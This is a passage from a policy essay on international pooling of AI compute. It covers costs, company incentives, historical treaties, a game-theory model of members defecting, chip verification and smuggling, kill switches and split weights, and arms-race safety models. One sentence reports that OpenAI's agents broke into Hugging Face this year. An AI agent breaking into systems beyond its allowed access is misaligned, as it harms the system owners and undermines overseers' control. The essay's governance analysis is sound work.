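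The *Blueprint* has to show that the project's members could keep up. It notes that DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came fairly close to the frontier at lower cost, and argues that the project would be useful even if it didn't lead. Even a failed attempt would leave behind trained people, good data and data centres. It also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That number includes people who have already moved to American companies, so some of the 87 would be available only if they came home.

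Juijn and colleagues show what a serious attempt might cost. Using prices from 2024, they estimate €31.5 billion over three years:

- €13 billion for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, each with two AI chips
- €6.5 billion for buildings, cooling and similar equipment
- €5 billion to connect the chips
- €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff
- €2.5 billion for energy and other running costs.

They meant this to match the leading private companies by 2026, but it now looks far too small. The plan would spend about €10.5 billion a year in total, less than Anthropic may pay under a single rental contract.

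Juijn and colleagues expect the American companies to keep their advantage in chips and experience, so they do not want Europe to copy them. They would divide the laboratory's compute among three to ten research programmes on neglected ways to make AI trustworthy, such as systems with mathematical limits on their behaviour. If these failed, the laboratory could rent its chips to companies and universities, although renting out chips a few years old would recover only part of the cost. This is a good case for a public research laboratory, but a much weaker one for expecting Europe to have its own frontier models, which the plan also promises.

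The money could come from joint EU borrowing, or from a mixture of EU, national and private funds. Juijn and colleagues think taking it from the existing EU budget is unrealistic. They also oppose dividing the machines among all the countries, because chips that train a model together must exchange data very quickly.

### Why companies would hand over what they own

Private companies own most of the chips and employ most of the researchers that the American-led plans need. Belfield, who gives the fullest account of how to persuade them to take part, estimates that buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars and expects seizing them to meet fierce legal and political opposition. Their executives also hold much of their wealth in company shares, which would lose value if the companies could not profit from frontier AI.

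He would therefore let them profit as investors and contractors. The American government would help with land, permits, electricity and security. Later, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership for a time. A company could still refuse to join, but without those chips it would have to train smaller models or build on the partnership's. A frontier developer would therefore have little real choice about joining.

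MacAskill similarly proposes combining rewards for companies with a government ban on frontier training outside the project. Companies could compete for development contracts, buy non-voting shares and work on training runs larger than they could afford alone. Goldstein and Salib would have their project offer researchers the highest pay and the most compute, but they do not explain how shareholders in OpenAI or DeepSeek would be compensated.

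The *Blueprint* and *CERN for AI* mostly avoid this problem by proposing new laboratories. Under both proposals, companies would contribute data, skills or money and turn the research into products. Juijn and colleagues warn that some private partners might sacrifice trustworthiness for speed, and want the laboratory's leaders to guard against it.

A company that expects to win the race has little reason to join any of these projects if its competitors can stay out. It would be more willing to join if the same law bound it and its competitors, since none would then fall behind by complying. The American-led plans therefore depend on the United States being willing to restrict its own industry, whatever the allies offer.

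### What Britain refused to give up

Britain faced a similar choice in 1950. France invited it to join the negotiations on coal and steel, but only if it accepted in advance the principle of an authority with power to bind its members. Clement Attlee's Labour government offered to take part without that commitment. France refused, and the British cabinet declined the invitation on 2 June. The Netherlands had doubts too, but it joined the talks and reserved the right to change its mind.

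Britain had more to give up than most of the countries that joined the European Coal and Steel Community. It mined about as much coal as the six members combined and did not need the Ruhr's. Labour had nationalised the mines in 1947 and was about to nationalise steel, so joining would have meant giving a foreign body power over industries it was only just bringing under public control. Attlee told Parliament that he would not give vital economic forces to an authority that was "utterly undemocratic" and answered to nobody.

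The six went ahead without Britain, which signed an association agreement with the Community in 1954 and became a full member only in 1973, under rules that others had written. The United States is in a similar position today, because it has the most compute and needs its partners least. Its refusal would have more serious consequences than Britain's did in 1950, because the six had enough coal and steel for a working community without Britain, while all the countries outside the United States and China together have only about 18% of the world's AI compute.

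### What members would give up today

Governments would find it hardest to give up their freedom to decide how their militaries use AI. Intelsat's members largely avoided this problem because their armed forces could and did build separate satellite systems. Members of MacAskill's project could not do the same with AI, because they would have banned frontier training outside the project. If the American military wanted a new model, the project would presumably have to deploy it. Deployment takes two thirds of the votes, so a group of allies could block it. Belfield's partnership would instead constrain the allies, because the United States would get the most advanced capabilities first and could limit what its partners received.

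Members would also have to share industrial secrets. Abecassis and colleagues point out that AI developers rely more on trade secrets than on patents. Unlike a patent, which a company still owns after licensing it, a secret cannot be taken back once shared. Under the UK Foreign Office's text of the Intelsat agreement, members could use inventions from the project's contracts without paying royalties, but only for the joint satellite system, and the agreement left out rocket technology. American arms-export rules also made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite programmes. A training method would be much harder to restrict to one project than a satellite invention, since a researcher who knows the method can use it anywhere.

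Tighter security would protect some of these secrets but burden the people working on them. Belfield writes that government sites often require checks on employees' finances and private lives, approval for foreign travel and work in windowless rooms. He expects such rules to slow research and drive some people away.

Members of MacAskill's project would jointly decide which countries were not in good standing and end AI-related trade with them. The Dutch government could therefore lose the final say over where ASML sells its chipmaking machines. Goldstein and Salib's plan would instead require the United States to give up the export controls that keep advanced chips from China.

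A government that pays for a joint project usually wants contracts in return. Intelsat's agreement handled this fairly well by awarding contracts on price and quality. When bids were equally good, the organisation tried to spread the work roughly in proportion to members' shares. Euratom's members insisted on a fair return and ended up with a scattered research centre. AI projects have less work to share out. *CERN for AI* would spend €13 billion of its €31.5 billion on Nvidia's chips. It would also have at most five campuses for the EU's 27 members, so most governments would have to tell their voters that the money was going elsewhere.

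Members without a data centre would depend on the laws of the countries that had one, as Iran depended on French law for its share of Eurodif. The permanent Intelsat treaty let the organisation own property and go to court in its own name. The same rights would help a compute pool, but a host government could still seize its data centres, whereas no host government could seize Intelsat's satellites in orbit.

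Attlee's complaint about democracy was partly wrong about the High Authority, because the final treaty let an assembly of national parliamentarians dismiss the Authority. MacAskill's plan has no such assembly. German voters could replace their own government, but that government would have only a few percent of the votes on the project's board. The board would help set the AI's principles, which could affect how it answers questions about politics or religion in every member country. Goldstein and Salib's separate national versions would reduce this problem. Belfield argues that an allied project would at least prompt public debate in several countries, whereas the United States kept the Manhattan Project secret even from most of its own government.

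Countries that now rent American or Chinese models would lose less than it sounds. Their voters have no say over how OpenAI or DeepSeek trains its models, so even a few percent of the votes in a joint project would be a gain, as shared control of the Ruhr was for West Germany. The United States, by contrast, would give up control it already has over the companies on its territory.

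## How could a member defect, and would the others notice in time?

A government that gives up part of its control over AI will want to know whether its partners are keeping the agreement. A member's temptation to defect depends on how much it would gain, how long the breach could go unnoticed, and what the others could still do once they found out.

### Six ways to break the agreement

- A hidden national project. A member trains its own frontier models outside the pool. The others learn nothing of this unless they find the chips or somebody talks.
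- Seizing shared data centres. The host government takes over the machines on its soil. The others know within hours but may be unable to stop it.
- Copying the weights. The original stays where it was, so the others may never find out.
- Carrying ideas home. Researchers return to their own country's companies and agencies knowing the pool's best training methods.
- Holding back. A member sends its second-best people and keeps its most useful findings at home. From outside, this looks much like having little to offer.
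- Leaving. A member stays until it has learned enough and then withdraws, perhaps in full accordance with the treaty.

The most likely forms of defection are probably holding back and carrying ideas home, because a government can deny them and may not even regard them as cheating. The greatest danger is a hidden project that starts from a copy of the pool's weights, because it would need fewer chips and be harder to find.

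### How quickly the others must notice

Game theorists study this problem with a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice in every period. Suppose two members each choose whether to keep the agreement or cheat. If both keep it, each gets R. If only one cheats, it gets T, which is larger than R. If both cheat, each gets P, which is smaller than R. Members value a payoff in the next period at d times the same payoff now, where d is between 0 and 1.

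Suppose also that each member keeps the agreement until it discovers cheating and then cheats for ever. If cheating goes unseen for k periods, the two choices are worth:

- keeping the agreement: R/(1 − d)
- cheating: (T(1 − dᵏ) + P·dᵏ)/(1 − d), which is T for k periods and P from then on.

Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The left side is the weight that a member gives today to the moment its punishment would begin. With R = 3 and P = 1, the lowest d that supports cooperation is:

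| Payoff from cheating (T) | Unseen for one period | Unseen for four periods |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

If a period is three months, the 0.84 means a member must value a payoff a year away at least half as much as one today. Most governments could probably do that. When the prize for cheating is 50, they would have to value the later payoff 96% as much, which would be hard for a government facing an election.

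A member that expects the race to end soon also has less reason to cooperate. With T = 5, a government that discounts the future by 2% a quarter would keep the agreement even if cheating went unseen for 34 quarters. If it also sees a 10% chance each quarter that the race will be settled whatever it does, its discount factor d falls to about 0.88, and it would keep the agreement only if the others would notice cheating within five quarters. At that lower d, with T = 50, it would cheat even if the others noticed after one quarter.

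A decisive lead is worse still, because the others can no longer punish the member that has it. Suppose a cheater has a chance q of gaining such a lead before anyone notices, and then collects T for good. The condition becomes

(1 − q)·dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Even a perfectly patient member will cheat once q, the chance of getting away with it, exceeds (R − P)/(T − P). That limit is 50% for T = 5 but only about 4% for T = 50. The payoffs are invented, but whatever the exact numbers, a small chance of getting away with cheating is enough to undermine the agreement when the prize is very large.

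A pool can deter cheating by detecting it sooner (lower k), making it less rewarding (lower T) or punishing it harder (lower P). If lasting sanctions cut P from 1 to −5, the d needed to deter cheating falls from 0.84 to 0.67 when T = 5 and cheating goes unseen for four periods. When T = 50 and cheating goes unseen for one period, it falls only from 0.96 to 0.85.

The model leaves out mistakes. If members permanently stop cooperating after any apparent violation, one false alarm would end a sound agreement, so inspectors have to be accurate as well as quick. The model also assumes that members gain by cheating. If Katzke and Futerman are right that both the United States and China would prefer restraint as long as the other is restrained, the payoff from cheating (T) is below the payoff from mutual restraint (R), and neither wants to cheat. Each would still need some way to check that the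 other also preferred mutual restraint.

### What co-owners can see

Co-owners can see what happens in their shared data centre, but not in a cluster that a partner keeps elsewhere. Members would therefore need to track chips and inspect sites outside the pool too. This would not require joint ownership, just as Euratom's inspections don't.

The most detailed plan for this comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they want to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities, possibly for decades, because they fear it would cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and each could veto its decisions. The draft has five main controls:

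- Training. Members ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. Runs above 10²² need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Models that already exist may receive at most 10²³ calculations of further training.
- Location. Within 120 days, members place every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips in a facility they have declared. They update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.
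- Production. Monitors follow new AI chips from the factory to a declared facility. A factory that they cannot monitor has to stop making them.
- Use. Inspectors check what the chips are doing with cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared jobs. If they can't tell, the owner must switch the chips off.
- Suspect sites. A country must open a suspect site within 24 hours of a request from the coalition's council, up to 20 times a year.

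Companies would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay in place under inspection, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a bigger site and use it remotely.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would be affected. A cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10²² calculations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The limits are strict by present standards, since DeepSeek's V3 model took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Forethought's draft treaty would allow outsiders a thousand times as many calculations as Scher and colleagues would allow anyone.

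The amount of data that chips exchange would help inspectors tell training from inference. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that only run one, so slow cables between them prevent training but still allow inference. Implausible declarations are another clue. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a large AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

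The United States and China, the council's two initial members, could each veto an inspection of a suspect site on its own territory, because the council can order inspections only by consensus. A veto would itself look suspicious, and both countries would still watch each other through satellites, informants and intercepted communications. But if the purpose is to reassure the two main rivals, it would be better to let each order a fixed number of inspections on the other's territory.

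### What inspectors could miss

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government has the will to adopt their plan, that their numbers are best guesses, that better algorithms could make the plan ineffective, and that inspections could leak secrets. They also accept that a country that openly broke the agreement might be able to build dangerous AI quickly, because the chips would still exist. Destroying the chips and the chip factories could extend the time needed to a decade or more, but the world would lose the benefits of the AI it already has.

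The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets members keep running existing models, partly because in August 2025 these did not seem able to speed up AI research much. In 2026, METR found that Anthropic's pace had doubled and that AI labour was probably behind most of the increase, which suggests that models can now speed up research considerably. An agreement signed today would therefore also have to monitor some inference, and Scher and colleagues are unsure how well anyone could do that.

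Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into three tasks: watching known chips, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to stay manageable, because inspectors can switch off a site they are unsure of and only a handful of companies make the essential parts. Finding hidden chips is the weak point, and the eight proposals they reviewed focus less on it than on watching known sites.

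How much a hidden cluster matters depends on its size and the limit it is meant to evade. The training times for 10²⁴ below come from Scher and colleagues, and those for 10²⁷ are a thousand times longer. The last column is based on Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ calculations | Time to 10²⁷ calculations | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | About 4 months | Difficult to hide, but nobody could rule it out |
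| 10,000 | 28 hours | Just over 3 years | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, unless the owner conceals it |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 4 months | 317 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |

A strict limit is much harder to verify than a loose one. To break a limit of 10²⁷ calculations within a year, a cheater would need a cluster big enough that intelligence agencies would probably find it. It could break a limit of 10²⁴ in under two weeks with a cluster that looks like an ordinary commercial building. But the loose limit gets harder to justify as algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, then in a little over six years a run of 10²⁴ calculations will achieve what a run of 10²⁷ achieves now. This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips.

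A member could also break a limit without winning the race. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be about half a percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. It would struggle to overtake a pool that kept training at the frontier with millions of chips, even if it used the pool's methods, but it could take the lead if the pool had stopped. Hidden projects are therefore most dangerous to the agreements that slow AI down the most.

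The evidence on what inspectors can find is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10,000 rests on one open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out legal obstacles, what happens after someone detects a violation, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that developers are getting better at spreading training across many small sites, which weakens inspections. Whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip would still work.

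An agreement would also start with incomplete records of who owns the existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million leading AI chips, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. They estimate that further work could trace all but around a million of the rest. No member could prove that these remaining chips aren't all in one secret data centre, although nobody thinks they are.

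### What smuggling shows about tracking

The United States already tries to keep advanced chips out of China, and its difficulties are the best available evidence on how well governments can track them. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which designs most AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers had taken the company's advanced chips to China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reported that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain.

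Prosecutors have described several schemes this year, which the courts have yet to test in full:

- In March, American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting at least $2.5 billion of servers to China. Choudhury (2026), in *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*, reports that the group allegedly used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector.
- In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 of Nvidia's B300 servers. They called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).
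- In October, federal agents arrested the owner of a Californian technology company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers, as announced in the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026).

At 2025 prices, $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 H100s. This estimate is rough because a server's price covers more than its chips, and newer chips deliver more performance per dollar. Still, a single scheme of that size could have supplied a cluster near the top of the size range that Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might hide.

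EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes a common pattern of seemingly legitimate companies, stops in Southeast Asia and false labels. Chinese developers can also leave the chips abroad and use them over the internet. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports of this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). A register that recorded only each chip's location would miss remote use, so inspectors would also need to know who the customers were.

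A treaty would not necessarily fail in the same way. Export controls rely heavily on sellers' paperwork, and the Chinese government has no reason to help enforce them. Under the draft agreement, inspectors could watch each transfer, and China would be obliged to help find chips on its own territory. But a member that decided to cheat would behave much as buyers do now, and it could offer smugglers official protection. The alleged use of fake equipment is the most worrying detail for a treaty because it was a way to defeat a physical inspection, not just a check of paperwork.

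Past smuggling would also make any future agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have already been smuggled into China, a lower range than Epoch AI's. China would have to declare those chips, and American negotiators could not be sure that it had declared them all. A hidden project would need far fewer than several hundred thousand chips to break either limit.

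### Ideas, staff and the right to leave

Chip records don't help against a member that takes the pool's ideas for its own use. Scher and colleagues would address this by restricting research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train, and by having American and Chinese officials interview the people who used to do it. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to keep track of. But a joint laboratory would exist to do the research they want to restrict. Its members would learn its methods even if nobody meant to steal them, and the laboratory would get little done if it hid those methods from its own staff.

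It is even harder to prove that a member is holding back, because inspectors cannot find an idea that a researcher never mentioned. The best remedy is probably to make sure members have nowhere else to use their best people. Urenco's governments did this when they agreed to develop centrifuges commercially only through their partnership. If members of a compute pool kept their national laboratories open, each would be tempted to favour its own.

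Most treaties let members leave, and Scher and colleagues try to make leaving unattractive. Under their proposal, a departing country would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable all its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. If it later tried to build dangerous AI, the others could respond with sanctions, then sabotage, and, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres.

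That might deter a small country, but it is much less believable for the two that matter most, the United States and China. If the United States left, it would have to surrender or disable most of the world's AI compute, and it could refuse. China would then have to decide whether to attack data centres in a country with thousands of nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues themselves point to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite the sanctions that followed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise finds that it is hard to design shared export controls that would still work if one country decided to break them.

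### Kill switches and split weights

Partners can't prevent a host from taking over a data centre on its own soil, but they can try to make the takeover worth less. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* would do this by having the nine founders hold kill switches and split weights. Both measures lower T, the payoff from defecting in the repeated game. Speed of detection hardly matters here, because everyone would notice a takeover.

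A kill switch works only if the host cannot remove it, and the host would have engineers on the site and could plan the seizure for months. Scher and colleagues doubt that the security features of today's chips would stop a determined state. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop controls that could resist a state's secret tampering. That estimate assumes the state fears being caught, but a host that had already sent in troops would not. Even a working switch would do little to set back a host that could easily buy more chips. Losing the chips would hurt Germany badly, while the United States could order replacements from its own companies, though it would lose time.

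The risk of a wrongful shutdown also depends on how many leaders must agree to press the switch. If any one of nine leaders could do it, and each had a 2% chance a year of doing so by mistake, under pressure or because someone had stolen the codes, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be about 17% a year. If two leaders had to agree, and their errors were independent, it would be about 1%. But to block a shutdown, a host would then need to win over or delay only all but one of the other leaders, instead of all of them.

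Splitting the key to the encrypted weights relies on sounder technology. Cryptographers can divide the key into nine pieces, one for each founder, so that any six pieces can rebuild it but five reveal nothing. A host that stole a copy of the encrypted weights would need five other founders' pieces to read it. Any four founders could also lock everyone out by withholding their pieces, which could be a useful brake or a form of blackmail.

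Split keys protect a model that the members have decided not to release much better than one they use every day. To run a model, the chips have to work with its weights in readable form or decrypt them inside the chip, and the host has the chips. Special hardware can make the weights harder to extract, but a government with physical access and plenty of time is the hardest attacker to stop. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to keep weights from a determined state without a government's help, but in a pool, the government providing that help could also be the thief.

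Neither device addresses hidden projects, borrowed ideas or staff kept at home. They are useful mainly because they reduce and delay what a host gains by turning on its partners.

For a pool of rivals, Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might install shutdown switches in each other's clusters. Switches that acted immediately would be dangerous, because a country planning to break the agreement would begin by shutting down its rival's chips, and a country that feared this would have a reason to act first. They also mention chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. If each licence lasted a few months, a country refused renewal would have time to negotiate before its data centres shut down, and neither side could disable the other in a surprise attack. Finally, they suggest putting important machines in third countries, which could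 confiscate them if the owner left the agreement. This would need no new chip technology, but the United States and China would have to find hosts they both trusted.

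## Do pools among allies calm the race or harden it?

Pool members have less to fear from defection if they already trust each other, and today's pools consist of allies or friendly states. None includes both the United States and China, but these pools could affect the race between those two by changing the number of competitors or making either government feel more threatened.

### What the existing pools share

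EuroHPC's members share time on publicly owned supercomputers. Canada joined on 30 October 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026). Canadian researchers and start-ups can now use Jupiter, a large machine in Germany, and the other supercomputers the EU helps fund. Europe and Canada together still trail the giant American data centres, according to Loupia's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* (2026). EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) reports that Jupiter is among the world's ten most powerful systems in the TOP500, but AI companies mostly don't enter their clusters in that ranking.

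The EU's gigafactories would be bigger and mostly private. On 30 July the European Commission invited bids for up to seven of them. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), public funding would be up to €10 billion, about half of it from the EU budget, and the Commission hopes to attract at least €20 billion in private investment. That €30 billion is only about 18 days of combined capital spending by five big American technology companies. The first gigafactories should open around the middle of 2028.

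The newest pool is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory that Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December. The Élysée, the French president's office, gives the terms in *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). The laboratory will start with more than €1 billion. Its private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years. The member states also plan to give it 100 million GPU hours a year on public machines (GPUs are the chips that do most AI work). The laboratory should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

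Supplying 100 million GPU hours would take about 11,400 chips running nonstop for a year. xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips in 2025, could supply that many hours in three weeks. Noetra, a Japanese industrial consortium that builds AI for robots, plans a cluster of about 27,500 chips for itself. Chip counts are only a rough guide, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one, but no plausible adjustment would make EFAI's share a frontier cluster. The share could still support a good deal of research, including about 35 training runs a year as large as the final one for DeepSeek's V3.

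The 24 signatories of the US-led Pax Silica coordinate the supply of minerals, chips and other things that AI needs, but they don't share computing power through it. Japan and South Korea signed early, and the EU followed in June 2026, although France had at first objected.

### What the founders say they want

EFAI's founders want to keep talented researchers in Europe, create start-ups and strengthen the continent's "technological sovereignty". They also want it to look beyond today's language models and pursue ideas that are too slow to pay off for investors and too expensive for universities. Closing the Paris conference where they launched it, President Macron said of Europe, "we can win this race and we want to win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen stressed that both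 the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year.

The other pools have similar aims. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) reports that the Commission wants the gigafactories to provide "sovereign" infrastructure. Canada and the European Union spoke in their *Joint Statement* (2026) of reducing shared vulnerabilities and making supply chains more resilient. Brookings describes Pax Silica as useful protection against Chinese pressure, but also a product of American interests in the competition with China.

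Politicians often use competitive language to justify research that threatens nobody, so such language doesn't prove that a pool will make the race worse. EFAI's commitment to open science should reassure outsiders, because a laboratory that publishes its results cannot keep a decisive capability to itself. But careless developers could also use those results, and none of its founders' announced aims would oblige EFAI to slow down.

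### From five racers to two blocs

A larger alliance might have more effect. In the Armstrong model, the safety level that each racer chooses is s = m/(n·e), where n is the number of racers, e is their enmity and m measures how much capability counts. With m at 1, some possible outcomes are:

| Racers | Enmity | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Two blocs | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| Two blocs | 0.6 | 0.83 |
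| Two blocs | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| Two blocs | 1.0 | 0.50 |

Going from five racers to two greatly increases safety if enmity stays the same. But if enmity rises from 0.4 to 1, the whole gain disappears, because the number of racers times enmity (n·e) is 2 both before and after.

Enmity in the model cannot exceed 1, so merging five competitors into two blocs can fail to help only if enmity starts at 0.4 or below. If enmity started at 0.6, for example, safety would rise from 0.33 to at least 0.5 however hostile the blocs became. Forming blocs is therefore most likely to backfire when the existing race is fairly friendly.

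A merger can also raise average enmity without making anyone more hostile. Suppose four American labs each have an enmity of 0.2 towards one another and 1 towards a Chinese lab, which makes their average 0.4. If the four merge, the Chinese lab is their only remaining rival and the average rises to 1. The merged lab would have about as much reason to cut corners as the four labs did separately. The Chinese lab would probably take more care, since it would face one hostile rival instead of four, so this merger would still do some good.

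Bringing Canada, Germany and Japan into an American project would add money and equipment but remove hardly any competitors from the race, because the leading Western labs are nearly all American. The United States could merge its own companies without these allies. The allies would mainly affect how far ahead the project got and how threatening it looked to Beijing.

An alliance can calm relations among its members while hardening a larger rivalry. Rosato argues that the coal and steel pool did this by uniting France and West Germany against the Soviet Union. Europe avoided war, but the pool did not slow the nuclear arms race between the superpowers.

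### What a lead would be for

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy want democracies to pool their sites, electricity, capital and supply chains so that they stay ahead of authoritarian countries. They argue that an authoritarian lead would raise the risk of catastrophic accidents, because authoritarian governments are more likely to suppress dissent and hide failures. This is plausible, and journalists and courts make it harder for an American company to conceal an accident. But a democratic lead does not remove the danger, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face this year were OpenAI's.

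They also consider the American lead fragile. In their financial model, the United States and the United Arab Emirates are the most attractive places to build a data centre, mainly because projects there finish quickly. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. A coalition could put new clusters wherever the grid had spare capacity, which would protect its lead from local opposition or slow permits in any one country.

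MacAskill wants a large lead for a different reason. It would let the leader stop for a few months at dangerous moments. The Armstrong model supports him up to a point. When all racers know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between racers. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4. If the allies double their lead to 0.4 but enmity doubles to 1 in response, safety is still 0.4.

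A lead also has to be long enough to allow a pause. Abecassis and colleagues found that the best open-weight models were only about three months behind closed ones on some measures. If the allies' lead over China is similar, a pause of much more than three months would use it up. A government must also be willing to let its lead shrink during a pause. US Treasury Secretary Bessent says American labs need to stay ahead because that is the best defence against Chinese models that hackers are using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An official who sees a lead as a defence will be reluctant to give any of it up.

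An allied project could make a pause more likely if its treaty required one at a specified point, such as when a model showed a dangerous ability in testing. Without such a rule, the allies could use each month of their lead either for caution or to build more capability, and the companies and agencies involved would have good reasons to prefer capability.

### One project and too much power

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar tentatively oppose merging Western AGI development, mainly because they worry it would concentrate too much power. They are unsure whether a merger would ease the race, because it would end competition among Western labs but might make China race harder.

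Concentration of power is a serious worry. While several labs have similar models, anyone who tries to use one to take over a government or dominate an economy will face others with nearly the same tools. A single project removes that check, because whoever controls it has capabilities that nobody else in the alliance can match. Customers and voters would also have no second lab to compare its safety claims against.

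Allies could supply a different check if the project's rules let them block important decisions. Forethought's plan would let them do so in some cases, though the United States could end up with enough votes to act alone. Belfield's plan would give them no vote. An international project in which allies had real vetoes would probably concentrate power less than a purely American one, but more than several competing companies do now.

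Concentrating power inside the alliance could also make China more hostile, because a single American-led project with most of the world's chips would be more frightening than a group of competing companies. Some of that fear already exists. The Chinese government may not see much difference between Google and an official project if it thinks Washington could take over Google's models in a crisis.

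### A third pole

Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan, South Korea and other middle powers pool large training runs, some research, computing infrastructure and testing so that they depend less on the United States and China. Each country and company would keep control of its own applications. Brookings does not want them to match either superpower or to cut themselves off from American suppliers. It recommends focusing on robotics and industry, especially hospitals, power grids, railways and other services for which buyers may care more about who controls the system than about its price.

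Recent American policy gives middle powers a good reason to worry about depending on American models. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order. A hospital or factory that had built its systems on those models would have lost access without breaking any rule.

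Funding is a bigger obstacle than motivation. Brookings estimates that a serious effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds can provide only tens of billions. It suggests filling part of the gap through ordinary government purchasing. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, and firm orders from them would give companies a reason to invest. Europe's record with joint projects is mixed. Airbus had a corporate structure, a balance sheet and launch customers, and it became a successful planemaker. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, spent years on standards and pilot schemes and never produced a serious competitor to the American firms.

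The United States might also object. Brookings expects that Washington could attach conditions to chip licences and cloud contracts, use its security relationships to discourage countries from joining, or impose tariffs on national security grounds. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to governments, which said that signing the Pax Silica declaration was incompatible with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." Reuters could not establish whether the department sent it. The letter's immediate target was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members. (Kazakhstan has joined both groups.) But the wording is broad enough to also cover an independent pool of middle powers.

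A third pole like the one Brookings describes would not add a racer at the frontier, so it would neither calm nor harden the race very much. The *Blueprint* by Abecassis and colleagues is more ambitious, and if it succeeded, it could make matters worse by adding a frontier competitor. With two racers and an enmity of 1, safety is 0.5, and a third equal competitor would lower it to 0.33. To keep safety at 0.5, the newcomer would have to bring average enmity down to about 0.67. It might reduce enmity somewhat by acting as a neutral host or a trusted tester, but a third country with its own frontier models would also have its own secrets to protect.

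The Brookings proposal would also let members pursue national projects and work with American or Chinese firms, as long as they didn't divert shared assets or endanger the group's security. That is sensible for a coalition that wants to attract members, but it means joining would not oblige anyone to train fewer or smaller models.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

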